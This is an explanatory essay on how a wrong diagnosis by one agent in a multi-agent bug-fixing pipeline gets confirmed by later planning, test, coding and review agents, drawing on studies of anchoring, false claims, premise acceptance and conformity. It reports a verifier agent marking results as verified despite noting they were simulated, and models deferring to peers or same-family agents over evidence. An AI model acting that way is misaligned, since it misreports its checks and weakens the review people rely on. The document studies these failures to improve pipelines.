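# Correlated failure in multi-agent pipelines: how a wrong diagnosis is confirmed downstream, and what independent review can do

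## How a wrong diagnosis can pass every check in a pipeline

A multi-agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents in which each agent's output is the next one's input. In a pipeline that repairs software bugs, one agent diagnoses the cause, and others plan the repair, write a test, change the code and review the change. If the diagnosis is wrong and the other agents rely on it, each of them can do its own job correctly and pass every check while the bug remains. This is an example of correlated failure, in which two or more agents are wrong on the same case more often than they would be by chance.

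### Agents, pipelines and the division of work

Here, an agent is a language model that works towards a task using tools, which let it read files or run commands. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for those in which developers have set the path in code. A bug-fixing pipeline can combine the two, with developers setting the order of the stages and the agent choosing what to read and run within each stage.

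The pipeline's stages follow the steps of a repair. An agent has to understand the bug report, locate the fault, write a patch and validate it, usually by running tests (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*). It starts with only a user's description of a symptom, which may not hint at the cause, so the pipeline needs a diagnosis, a claim about the root cause of an observed fault. If customers are paying twice, for example, the diagnosis might be that the order status is out of date, and that diagnosis may be wrong.

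Successful repair depends a good deal on the diagnosis. For 300 real bugs, Smytzek and colleagues computed a short description of how the program's failing runs differ from its passing ones, and added it to the bug reports that five repair agents received. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of bugs resolved rose from 48.5% to 70.9%. The descriptions came from the developers' own tests for those bugs. Teams seldom have such tests when a new bug is reported, so gains in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

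One agent can do the whole job, like the minimal one described in *SWE-Doctor* (2026), which tries to write a reproduction test (a test meant to trigger the reported bug), edits the code, re-runs the test and submits the patch. Developers split the job among several agents for various reasons. Some copy human teams. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) cites ChatDev, whose agents have roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester. Linear chains are also easy to reason about, according to Augment Code's *Multi agent AI systems*, a vendor's guide. LeadDev's *Your AI coding agents might need an org chart* discusses writer-reviewer pairs, which appeal to developers because a separate reviewer should catch what the writer missed. Separate roles with saved records also let developers trace which agent did what, which is the aim of the planner-executor-critic chain that Barrak (2025) studies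 in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*.

It is less clear how common such chains are. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare, with coding tools the main exception. *A look inside our auto reliability agent pipeline*, from the software company mabl, describes a working example. The first agent works out what went wrong by reading the transcript of a finished session, without access to the code. It then passes on a structured review that the company treats as the source of truth for the repair.

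At that handoff, the diagnosis, one agent's conclusion, becomes a premise for agents later in the chain, which work from it without testing it. *Dittany* (2026), a study of how to repair multi-agent applications, describes the result as an intermediate finding that looks plausible but lacks support, and that leads the next agent to a well-formed continuation.

### The double charge

The following case is invented.

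An online shop charges some of its customers twice for one order. Before charging a card, the shop's program checks the order's status and sends a charge request to a payment provider only if the status is "unpaid". To save time, it reads the status from a cache, a copy of the database that can be a few seconds out of date.

The diagnosing agent reads the complaints, searches the code and finds the cache. It reports that the program charges the card again because the cached status is stale and still shows "unpaid" after the customer has paid. That would produce a double charge, but these customers were charged twice because of a timeout. The payment provider is sometimes slow, and when it doesn't respond within ten seconds, the program runs the charging step again. The original charge is still pending, and a little later both charges go through.

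The planning agent turns the report into an instruction to fetch the current status from the database immediately before every charge. The test agent writes a test that lets one charge complete, holds the cached status at "unpaid", runs the charging step again and counts two charges. This appears to reproduce the bug. The coding agent then makes the program refresh the status before charging. When the test runs again, the refreshed status is "paid", so the program stops and the test counts one charge. The older tests also pass. The reviewing agent compares the code with the plan, finds the refresh where the plan puts it, and approves the change.

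The double charges continue. When a request times out, the program now fetches a fresh status, but it is still "unpaid" because the shop marks an order as paid only after the provider confirms the charge. So the program retries the charge as before.

The downstream agents all did careful work. The test shows that a stale status can cause a double charge, and the new code prevents this. But the test cannot show that a stale status caused the double charges in the complaints.

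In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that silence after a request is no evidence of failure, since the response can get lost after the action has gone through. They cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which a naive retry after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. In another, LIMBO, putting an idempotency key on every write (a label that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request) cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Both benchmarks test AI agents rather than shops' payment code, but the mechanism is the same, and such a key would have fixed the shop's fault. No agent in the chain had a reason to propose one, because the plan was about the cache.

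Some wrong diagnoses do less damage. When Smytzek and colleagues gave their repair agents an explanation of a different bug, the agents resolved about as many bugs as they did with no explanation. Such an explanation is presumably easy to disregard. The stale-cache diagnosis is harder to dismiss because it fits the complaint and the code, and a test seems to confirm it.

### An unverified account from practice

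Zhu, a developer, describes a similar case from a real pipeline in *Your Agent Checked Everything. It Was Still Wrong*, though the account is self-reported, undated and unverified. In Zhu's workflow, one model writes the design, another writes the code, a third reviews it, and Zhu approves the result. The task was to integrate a vendor's software kit for a new microcontroller. The kit's startup file opened with a comment naming CSKY, a processor architecture, but the datasheet listed the chip's architecture as RISC-V.

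The comment was left over from another company's template, which the vendor had copied and never cleaned up. The vendor had also first shipped the kit for a sibling chip that did use CSKY, with the same comment at the top. The instructions below the comment were RISC-V, and a single text search for two instruction names was enough to show this, finding three matching lines.

Zhu counts this among three failures that went through the pipeline undetected. The design matched the task, the code matched the design, the reviewer confirmed the match, and all three agents let the outdated comment stand. The post includes no logs and doesn't trace how the comment passed from one agent to the next. It can illustrate the pattern but doesn't show how often it occurs.

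### Three questions a check can answer

A pipeline can report "approved" after checking whether the code matches the plan, whether the test passes, or whether the diagnosis is true. The word "approved" doesn't show which of these was checked.

Checking whether the code matches the plan compares two texts that the pipeline produced. In the shop, the plan came from the diagnosis and the code came from the plan, so a match is good evidence that the coding agent followed instructions, but no evidence about why customers paid twice.

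A test is a better check because it runs the program. But it compares the program's behaviour with an expectation written by an agent, and if that agent worked from the diagnosis, the expectation assumes the diagnosis is correct. When the same diagnosis also guides the code, the test and the code tend to be wrong together. The usual definition of success doesn't require a correct diagnosis. The prompt in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) instructed coding agents to find the failing tests, diagnose the root cause, apply a fix and verify it, but it defined success as zero compilation errors and zero test failures. The shop's repair would have met both criteria.

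Tests can catch errors in the premise as well as in the implementation, although the essay *Your Pipeline Is Laundering* claims they catch only implementation errors. A test that simulated a slow payment provider would have failed on the shop's new code, and an agent working directly from the complaints might have written one. The essay's example, a bug that Anthropic described in April 2026, is a poor one because the bug was an implementation error. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change that should have cleared a model's old reasoning once from idle sessions cleared it on every turn. The change passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. The essay also says that an agent wrote the code, which Anthropic doesn't say. The episode does show that a series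 of checks can miss even the kind of error it is meant to catch.

Only the question of whether the diagnosis is true tests the premise, and answering it requires facts from outside the chain of handoffs. The shop's payment records contain those facts. If a stale cache caused the extra charge, the database already showed "paid" when the program sent it. If a retry caused it, the database still showed "unpaid", and the two requests were ten seconds apart. One query would show which happened. Zhu's text search did the same for the processor. Both checks take little effort, but no agent in either pipeline had the job of running one.

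Reid and colleagues list a related weakness, the task verification gap, in which every agent checks its own piece and none checks the final output against the user's overall task. Closing that gap would help the shop somewhat, because an agent would then have to check whether customers actually still pay twice. But unless an agent can reproduce the conditions of the complaints before release, the shop will find out only afterward, at the customers' expense.

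Agents often have evidence against an error but don't act on it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent didn't mention it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Other verifiers reached the same wrong decision again from the same inputs. These figures are rough. The study reports no agreement check by human annotators, the tasks were mostly question answering, and a sample of failed runs cannot show how often agents use such evidence and recover.

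### Correlated failure and compounding error

There is a more familiar worry about long chains, that small unrelated errors add up, and it is easy to mistake the one for the other. Suppose a task takes *N* steps and each step is correct with probability *p*, whatever happens at the others. The chance that all are correct is *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. With *p* = 0.99, as Wang and colleagues calculate, it falls below one half at 69 steps. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the same relation for agents under attack: if a single agent returns a wrong result with probability *V*<sub>1</sub>, a chain of *d* agents does so with probability

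*V*<sub>*d*</sub> = 1 − (1 − *V*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*d*</sup>.

For five agents that each fail 5% of the time, the formula gives about a 23% chance that at least one fails. Both works treat it only as a baseline. It assumes that errors are independent, but models of the same family (from one developer, with a shared training lineage) often share biases. It also doesn't account for later agents that repair an earlier mistake.

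The double charge doesn't fit the formula. In the formula, each agent has a separate chance of making an error, and any one error spoils the result, so the risk grows with each agent added. In the shop, the only error came at the head of the chain, and four agents then carried out their instructions well. Because of that error, their outputs follow the instructions but don't resolve the complaint. A sixth agent with the same premise would add hardly any new risk or protection, and its approval would be weaker evidence than that of a reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the others'.

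*From Spark to Fire* (2026) formally defines the end state, false consensus, for agents that exchange messages over several rounds. Let *S*(*t*) measure how far a false statement has taken hold across the system at round *t*. The system has reached false consensus once *S*(*t*) exceeds a chosen threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds. The duration requirement distinguishes a persistent error from one that comes and goes.

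Agents can come to share an error through a shared premise, as in the shop, or through a shared blind spot, a kind of error they all tend to miss because they run on the same or similar models. Reid and colleagues count the use of one base model across many agents as a risk for this reason. Either cause can occur without the other. In Zhu's account, three different models filled the three roles, and the comment about the processor still got past all of them. If the account is accurate, it suggests that changing the model does little while the premise stays the same.

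The obvious remedy for compounding error is to make each agent more reliable. In the shop, that would mean a better diagnosing agent, since a better coding agent would only have added the same status refresh more easily. Another reviewer at the end of the pipeline may not help much either. In a numeric-finance setting, *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that a final check reduced the share of false claims that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%.

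## How the first agent settles on the wrong cause

The shop's diagnosing agent blamed the stale cache because that was the first plausible explanation it found. After that, the agent had little reason to look at the timeout.

Agents in published studies often go wrong in a similar way. They mistake a conspicuous symptom for the cause, search mostly around it, keep their diagnosis despite later evidence, and submit it before comparing it with another explanation. Few runs show all four steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

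### Taking the symptom for the cause

Cloud software consists of many small services that call one another, so a failure in one can raise an alarm in another that is working properly. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models trace such failures to their origin, using 300 fault cases from two demonstration systems. Each model received the alerts set off by a fault and information about which components depend on which. It had to return three ranked hypotheses, each naming a component and a type of fault. The six models were open-source and had 3 to 104 billion parameters. They answered in a single pass, alternated between reasoning and tool calls, or followed a plan they had drawn up first.

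At best, the models' three hypotheses included a fully correct one in 36% of cases on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one. These models are well behind current ones, so the rates are a poor guide to how today's agents perform. The study's list of 16 kinds of reasoning failure is more useful. One of them, "confused provenance", is blaming the component that reported a problem. For example, a web service logs an error in a downstream service, and the model names the web service as the root cause.

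Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of evidence at a time. Accuracy fell when they removed the alerts from logs or from metrics, but it usually rose when they removed the alerts from traces, which record the calls between services. The gain was up to about 7 percentage points for a complete hypothesis. The trace alerts were noisy and numerous, and the models tended to concentrate on the call relationships in them and ignore others, such as which machine a service ran on. Because the researchers changed only the evidence, this is fairly good evidence that prominent material can mislead a diagnosing agent.

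### How the early search shapes the answer

A related problem is that stronger agents can find the right file but miss the code that caused the failure. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agent receives the bug report, any accompanying logs and the code from before the fix. It has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure, and it is scored on how many of the blocks marked by human annotators it finds. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by a small margin. On average it found 86.1% of the right files but only 72.6% of the right blocks.

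The wording of the bug report strongly affects the diagnosis. Among bugs without a usable stack trace (the list of functions that were running at the crash), GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named a function at fault and 65.6% when it named no function, file or class at fault. Wording may not explain the whole gap, since people probably write vaguer reports about bugs that are harder to understand.

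One of the bugs comes from ZooKeeper, a program that keeps shared data consistent across a group of servers. An earlier change had let the servers keep their in-memory database while electing a new leader, to shorten the interruption. According to the report, server C records a transaction, and servers A and B restart before they receive it. A and B then form a new quorum, a majority that can act for the group. When C restarts, it replays the transaction from its disk and ends up with data that A and B lack.

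The bug report is mostly about leader election and quorums, and agents often narrowed their search early to a folder called "quorum". But the main faulty block is in a file one level up, in a shutdown function that leaves the old database in memory, so a keyword search inside the folder cannot find it. Agents that stayed in the folder still produced coherent explanations of how the servers had failed to synchronise. The benchmark's label for this bug also lists a second faulty block inside the folder, so their mistake was searching only there.

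A small difference in what an agent searches for can determine whether it finds the right cause. In two attempts at one ZooKeeper bug, GPT-5.3-Codex began by searching for terms related to the retained database. One attempt went on to the synchronisation code and blamed that. The other also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", opened the shutdown function and found the cause. In two attempts at another ZooKeeper bug, Hunyuan3 searched the same server logs, once for election states and once for errors and exceptions. Only the search for exceptions led to the right function.

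In these cases the model could evidently find the cause, but whether it did depended on a few early commands. Jiang and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. GPT-5.5 attempted each of 120 bugs three times, and for 16 of them it found all the blocks in only one or two of the three attempts.

How often agents get stuck is harder to measure. Jiang and colleagues examined 124 runs and counted a "late recovery" whenever the final diagnosis included neither of the first two source files the agent had opened. They found 26, only 9 of them among the 80 successful runs, and concluded that agents rarely revise an initial hypothesis. The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because an agent that opens the right file first has nothing to recover from. The other 17 late recoveries were among the 44 unsuccessful runs, so those agents moved on from their first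 files and still ended up wrong. In the remaining 27 unsuccessful runs, the agent's diagnosis named a file it had opened at the start, and these are the most likely cases of an agent getting stuck.

### Stopping before there is a rival

Settling on a cause too early is usually called anchoring. In the cloud study, GPT-5 labelled the failures in 3,073 runs. It was instructed to mark anchoring when a model had a chance to explore but offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. Abandoning a planned search without good reason also counted as a sign, such as when an agent says it should check three services but checks only one.

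The definition is easy to meet because the task required three hypotheses. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often seemed to add the second and third just to fill the list. A bug-fixing pipeline that asks for a single cause doesn't require any alternatives.

Anchoring was one of the four failures most clearly associated with wrong answers. A correct answer was at least 45% less likely when any one of them was present. Another of the four was failure to update a belief. The judge's instructions illustrate it with a model that blames a data store called Redis for discarding data, sees tool output showing that Redis is normal, and blames it anyway. This resembles the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues annotated, in which agents seldom acted on evidence against an error. But the label records only that the model kept its claim, not whether it reinterpreted the evidence to fit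 or ignored it.

The link between anchoring and wrong answers is also only a correlation. A difficult fault could make a model more likely both to fix on one idea and to be wrong. Hindsight may also have biased the judge, because its instructions refer to the correct answer as context. A judge that has the answer may be more likely to call a commitment premature when the final answer was wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the judged runs, with high agreement, but that doesn't rule out hindsight bias.

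Agents also stop investigating early when their diagnosis is correct. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 754 faults on a live test system and replayed them so that every agent could investigate the same incident with the same tools. For each fault, annotators listed the facts an investigation needs to establish, allowing for several routes to the same conclusion. GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one of the two systems and 29.4% on the other. Some agents named the right cause without tracing the failure to the component behind it, or without making the checks that would confirm the diagnosis.

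The agents had lists of the permitted components and fault types, which makes a lucky or well-informed guess easier than it would be in practice. Still, an agent that receives only the conclusion cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

### Why the agent gets no warning

An agent that writes code can test it by running it, but Jiang and colleagues point out that a diagnosis often has no such easy pass/fail check. Failures in distributed systems are hard to reproduce, so the agent has to reason from the code and whatever logs it has. Even when the agent could run the program, it sometimes gave up because it tried to recreate the whole incident when checking one part would have been enough.

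The shop's case was easier to resolve, because one query of the payment records would have identified the cause. That query is a discriminating test, an observation whose outcome depends on which of two diagnoses is correct. But the agent would have needed a second diagnosis to think of it. With only the stale cache in mind, an agent would naturally check whether a stale cache can cause a double charge, which it can.

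The diagnosis can have a large effect on the repair, though the evidence is thin. Jiang and colleagues took six bugs for which GPT-5.4 had produced both a good and a poor diagnosis, and had a repair agent attempt each bug three times with the good diagnosis, three times with the poor one, and three times with none. The agent edited the faulty code in 9 of 18 attempts with the good diagnosis, 2 of 18 with no diagnosis, and none with the poor one. The gap between the good and poor diagnoses is hard to attribute to chance, but the gap between the poor diagnosis and no diagnosis is far too small to show that a poor diagnosis is worse than none. Editing the right code also isn't the same as repairing it.

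### False claims about the code

Before an agent decides what is wrong with a program, it forms many beliefs about how the program works. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked such beliefs one by one in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026). They ran four open-weight models, two DeepSeek and two Qwen, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software tasks that often need changes of hundreds of lines. The tasks include new features as well as bugs, so the study covers more than diagnosis.

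These models write out their reasoning before each action. Another model extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the 400 runs, about 191 per run. An assessing agent then compared each claim with the original code, the task statement and the library documentation, and refuted 11.2% of them. The researchers reviewed 896 of the refuted claims and agreed in 773 cases, which lowers the estimate to 9.6%. This is a minimum, because nobody looked for false claims that the assessing agent had missed.

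The agents understood the task much better than the code. Before the adjustment for its mistakes, the assessing agent judged 5.5% of claims about the requirements to be false, compared with 13.5% of claims about the existing code and 14.7% of claims about how a fix would work. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the task statement sets out the requirements in detail, while the agent has to infer the code's behaviour from the parts it has read. Claims about where the code falls short, which include claims about what causes a bug, are the study's closest equivalent to a diagnosis. They made up only 2.3% of all claims, and in every model at least 10.2% of them were false.

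Most of the false claims were about real things. Of the claims the researchers confirmed to be false, only 11.3% referred to something that didn't exist or was the wrong item, while a third misstated what the existing code does. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a function to reject invalid settings and reasoned that the program would call it when loading its configuration. But the loader checked only the top-level sections, so it never called the function, and the program kept accepting invalid settings. An error like this is hard to spot because the function and the loader both exist, and it sounds natural that one would call the other.

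Agents also made early claims about the fix. In 30 to 49 of each model's 100 runs, the agent asserted within the first tenth of the run that some mechanism would meet a requirement. In one run, Qwen3.6 proposed a mechanism at step 1 of 63, before it had run any commands. Such early claims could be premature commitment, but they could equally be a sensible reading of a detailed task statement.

To find out which false claims did damage, the researchers studied the 188 runs that ended in an incorrect patch. For each one, they wrote an edit that made the patch pass its tests and searched the agent's reasoning for false claims related to what the edit had to change. They found at least one in 127 runs (about two thirds). They then replayed each run up to the moment before submission, told the agent the claim was wrong, and asked it to revise the patch.

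When the researchers corrected one claim at a time, the agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases. Correcting all the damaging claims in a run together resolved only 22 of the 188 failed tasks, or 11.7%. The two figures are compatible because a large patch can have several defects, and some were unrelated to any false claim the researchers had found. Sixty-one of the 188 runs had no such claim to correct.

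The 89.0% figure from the replays shows that the agents could repair the defect once they had the right information, but not that the false claim caused it. The researchers knew what was wrong with the patch when they chose the claims, and they gave the agent a fact that bore directly on the defect. An agent might well use that fact even if its earlier belief hadn't caused the mistake. The 11.7% figure doesn't show what an early correction would achieve, since the agent was revising a finished patch and not starting its investigation again.

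### Why counting false claims predicts little

A pipeline can't screen out bad runs by counting an agent's false claims, because successful runs contain many too. Of the 212 runs that resolved their task, 205 (96.7%) contained at least one false claim. The two runs with the most false claims, 128 each, both succeeded.

Failed runs contained more false claims than successful ones, an average of 25.2 compared with 17.9, but mostly because they contained more claims of every kind. The share of claims that were false differed by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the model. On the 38 tasks that some models resolved and others didn't, the difference was 1.9 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Better models don't necessarily make fewer false claims. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resolved 64 tasks and the older DeepSeek-V3.2 resolved 43, but the newer model made 60% more false claims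 because it wrote far more about each task.

Many false claims do no harm because the agent notices the mistake in time. Qwen3.8, for example, assumed that a library would treat version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, and corrected itself when its own check failed. Other false claims are harmless because they concern code that the patch doesn't rely on. In the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 was connected to a defect. A reviewer would have to know which claims the patch depends on, but the researchers used the failed tests to work that out.

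Passing the tests doesn't prove that a run's false claims were harmless. In one successful run, Qwen3.8 decided that the program was required only to accept a certain argument, and left the related feature switched off. The benchmark doesn't run the test that would have caught this.

Even a perfect check of this kind would have missed the error in the double-charge diagnosis. The diagnosis's claims about the shop's code are all true. Its false claim is about what happened to the customers who complained, which neither the code nor any library's documentation can settle. Under the study's rules, such a claim would count as unresolved, not false. In the 400 runs, 7.1% of claims were unresolved.

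## How later agents take over the diagnosis

In the shop's pipeline, the diagnosis shaped all the later work, even where no agent repeated it. The coding agent, for example, just added a status refresh, without writing that a stale cache had caused the double charges.

Under the test in *From Spark to Fire*, an agent has adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without the claim. The status refresh meets the second condition, because nothing else in the plan gave a reason to add one. Searching the agents' outputs for "stale cache" would miss this kind of adoption.

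### What a handoff leaves out

An agent that has investigated a fault has read particular files and logs, and it may have doubts or have considered other causes and dropped them. The next agent may receive little of this. *The Hallucination Snowball* describes chains in which each agent receives only its predecessor's text, without a confidence score, a record of where claims came from, or the source documents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that a single agent keeps its whole history in one memory, while a group of agents has to compress its history into messages.

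Each omission removes a chance to catch the error. Without the payment records, the planning agent cannot see that the two charge requests were ten seconds apart. Without a statement of confidence, a guess reads like an established fact. Without a list of ruled-out causes, the planning agent cannot see that the first agent ruled out none, which would have been a warning.

The next agent's instructions also steer it away from questioning the diagnosis, since its job is to plan a repair. *From Spark to Fire* separates factuality errors, which contradict the facts of the task, from faithfulness errors, which contradict or lack support in the material an agent received. That material includes messages from upstream agents, so the shop's plan is faithful, and a checker that compared it with the planning agent's inputs would find it supported.

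Experiments on language models suggest that later agents would often accept a wrong diagnosis even with better handoffs, because they rarely question a premise unprompted, tend to defer to other agents' answers, and are sometimes influenced by who is speaking.

### Accepting a flawed premise

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built 1,200 maths problems with deliberate flaws for *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*. In one, a library has 50 books, and the problem states first that 10% are in German and later that 20% are. The researchers gave the problems to 15 models, with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors, and counted how often the response pointed out the flaw.

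Without the instruction, the rate ranged from 4.0% for o4-mini to 40.5% for DeepSeek-V3. With it, the rate ranged from 53.5% to 77.9%, with o4-mini at 74.2%. These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the rates themselves are out of date. The gap is more interesting because it shows that a model could often find a flaw it would not have mentioned unasked. Some reasoning models found an inconsistency while working but left it out of the answer.

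In one type of task, which closely resembles a handoff, the model received a sound problem and had to continue a partial solution that contained a mistake. Models generally spotted direct contradictions more easily than procedural mistakes like this.

*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group, found the same gap in programming tasks. Across 1,800 tasks, 15 models reported between 12% and 57% of the faults when the prompt didn't tell them to look, and between 46% and 81% when it did. Only one of the three types of fault was a false statement, such as a comment that contradicted the code below it, like the outdated processor comment in Zhu's account. In the other two, something the task needed had been deleted, and noticing that something is missing is a different skill from doubting a claim.

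Neither result shows that an agent should always be told to check its premises. None of the maths benchmark's four measures counts how often a model objects to a sound problem, so some of the gain might come with false alarms. The benchmark also counts a model as failing if it works around a flaw without mentioning it.

A more serious limit for diagnosis is that the flaws in the maths problems were visible in the prompt, whereas the shop's plan contains no contradiction. Even a planning agent with perfect skill at premise critique could find nothing wrong with the plan unless it also had the complaints or the payment records.

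### Giving way to other agents' answers

Conformity here means giving up an answer because other agents agree on a different one. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured it in 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading scripted responses attributed to other agents. The table gives the share of a model's initially correct answers that it changed to the wrong answer in the script.

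| What the other agents said | General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | Hard science, multiple choice (GPQA) | Factual recall, free-form (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A majority gave a wrong answer, one agent the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four agents gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, stated with great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
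| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The top row is the closest to a handoff, since the planning agent hears from one diagnosing agent. The reviewing agent at the end instead sees a plan, a test and a code change that all agree. These may look like several opinions, but they all come from one diagnosis. A diagnosis normally comes with reasons, and a brief reason made the group slightly more persuasive, while a show of certainty made it less so.

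Lucky guesses inflate these rates, because a model gives up a guess easily. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when only one agent contradicted it. Four agents still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. When models abandoned a correct answer, 84% to 89% of the new answers were the one in the script, so random instability is not a good explanation either.

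With four wrong agents, conformity rates on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across models, and model size didn't predict which ones would conform. How well the models could answer on their own mattered more than size. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the better the models did alone, the less they conformed, with a correlation of −0.92. A diagnosis that arrives without its evidence is hard to check, so an agent working from it is probably nearer the high end of the conformity range.

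That is an inference, though. The models answered immediately, with any separate thinking mode switched off, and had no tools, whereas a coding agent can open files and run the program. But every model had already reached the right answer by itself before the pressure began, while a planning agent usually has no answer of its own because it has never attempted the diagnosis.

### Whether wrong agents mislead more than right ones correct

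Agents also correct one another, so a pipeline might still benefit overall if right answers spread as easily as wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested this in four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions and six scripted agents.

The baseline was a split group, in which three agents gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six agreed on one wrong answer instead, the share of correct answers that the models abandoned rose by 47.3 percentage points, from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six agreed on the right answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose by only 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

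The asymmetry is less general than the title suggests. The split group already favoured the right answer, three votes to one for any alternative, so agreement on a wrong answer was the bigger change from the baseline. The questions a model had got wrong were also probably harder. The average also covers models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed unanimous groups, abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. The corresponding figures for Gemma-2-9B were 18.4% and 5.0%.

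The larger models that Hussain and Nielbo tested were easier to correct than to mislead, judging by raw rates. On MMLU, a unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of correct answers, while a unanimous right group corrected about 60% of wrong ones. Models are therefore not always easier to mislead than to correct, but in both studies they followed a wrong group too readily.

Qu and colleagues also found that when a model had started with a wrong answer and all six agents agreed on a different wrong answer, the model switched to theirs in 56.8% of cases. Each switch turned two different errors into the same one, so comparing the agents' answers would then show agreement instead of a dispute.

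### Why standing firm has a cost

An obvious response to conformity is to tell agents to trust their own judgment. Hussain and Nielbo tested six ways of reducing conformity and scored each on resistance (how often a model keeps a correct answer when the group is wrong) and receptivity (how often it accepts a correction when the group is right).

Five of the methods changed the prompt but still asked for an immediate answer, and they mostly raised resistance while lowering receptivity. Reflection, the strongest of the published methods, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. To avoid this tradeoff, the researchers wrote their own prompt, which told the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. It still lowered receptivity by 10.7 points while raising resistance by 4.9. When resistance is plotted against receptivity,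 the averages for the five methods and the untreated models fall close to one downward line on each of the three question sets. Six averages are limited evidence of a trend, but the slope was also negative for 22 of the 23 models individually on MMLU, and for all of them on the other two sets.

An agent that sees only the conversation cannot tell a confident wrong message from a confident right one, so an instruction to resist applies to both.

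The sixth method, asking the model to reason step by step before answering, avoided the trade-off between resistance and receptivity only on MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. On those subjects, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. The method had no clear effect on subjects that depend on recall, and on the two harder question sets it again improved one measure at the expense of the other. The researchers separated derivable from recall subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which is a reason for some caution, although a rater who knew nothing of the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

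In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning cut the share of correct answers that small models abandoned when the group unanimously gave a wrong answer from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction.

For a diagnosis, the equivalent of a derivation is a check that doesn't depend on the report, such as querying the payment records. Hussain and Nielbo expect such a tool call to improve both measures, but they haven't tested it. If they are right, giving the shop's planning agent access to the records would work much better than telling it to be sceptical.

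### Authority labels and shared identity

Labels also have an effect, but it is mostly smaller. Qu and colleagues gave some of their scripted agents titles such as "team leader" or "research director". In the split group, models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers without a title and 20.6% with one. In the unanimously wrong group, one title raised the rate by only about two points, from 62.9%.

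They also increased the number of titled agents from one to five out of six. Models then moved towards the answer that the titled agents supported, by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Because the untitled agents always backed the opposite answer, each additional title also added a vote for the titled agents' answer. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the shift came from deference to authority and how much from the number of agents in agreement.

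Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, varied group identity. Twelve open-weight models faced seven agents that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 13.3% of cases when the agents had no group labels, 16.7% when the agents belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. The groups were AI or human, the same or a different model family, or simply blue and green.

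The same-family case matters most for pipelines, since many run one model in every role. When the other agents came from the same family, the rate rose from 13.3% to 16.4%. The rise was not statistically significant, though 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. The drop to 6.9% when the other agents came from a different family was clearer. It doesn't show better judgment, because the models had no more information about the answer than before, and if they discounted answers based on a label, they would presumably discount correct ones too.

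Credentials had a larger effect than family. Conformity rose to 19.6% when Soffer and colleagues described the other agents as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when they described them as not safety-aligned. Introducing a pipeline's first agent as the expert on root causes could have a similar effect on later agents, although neither study tested that description.

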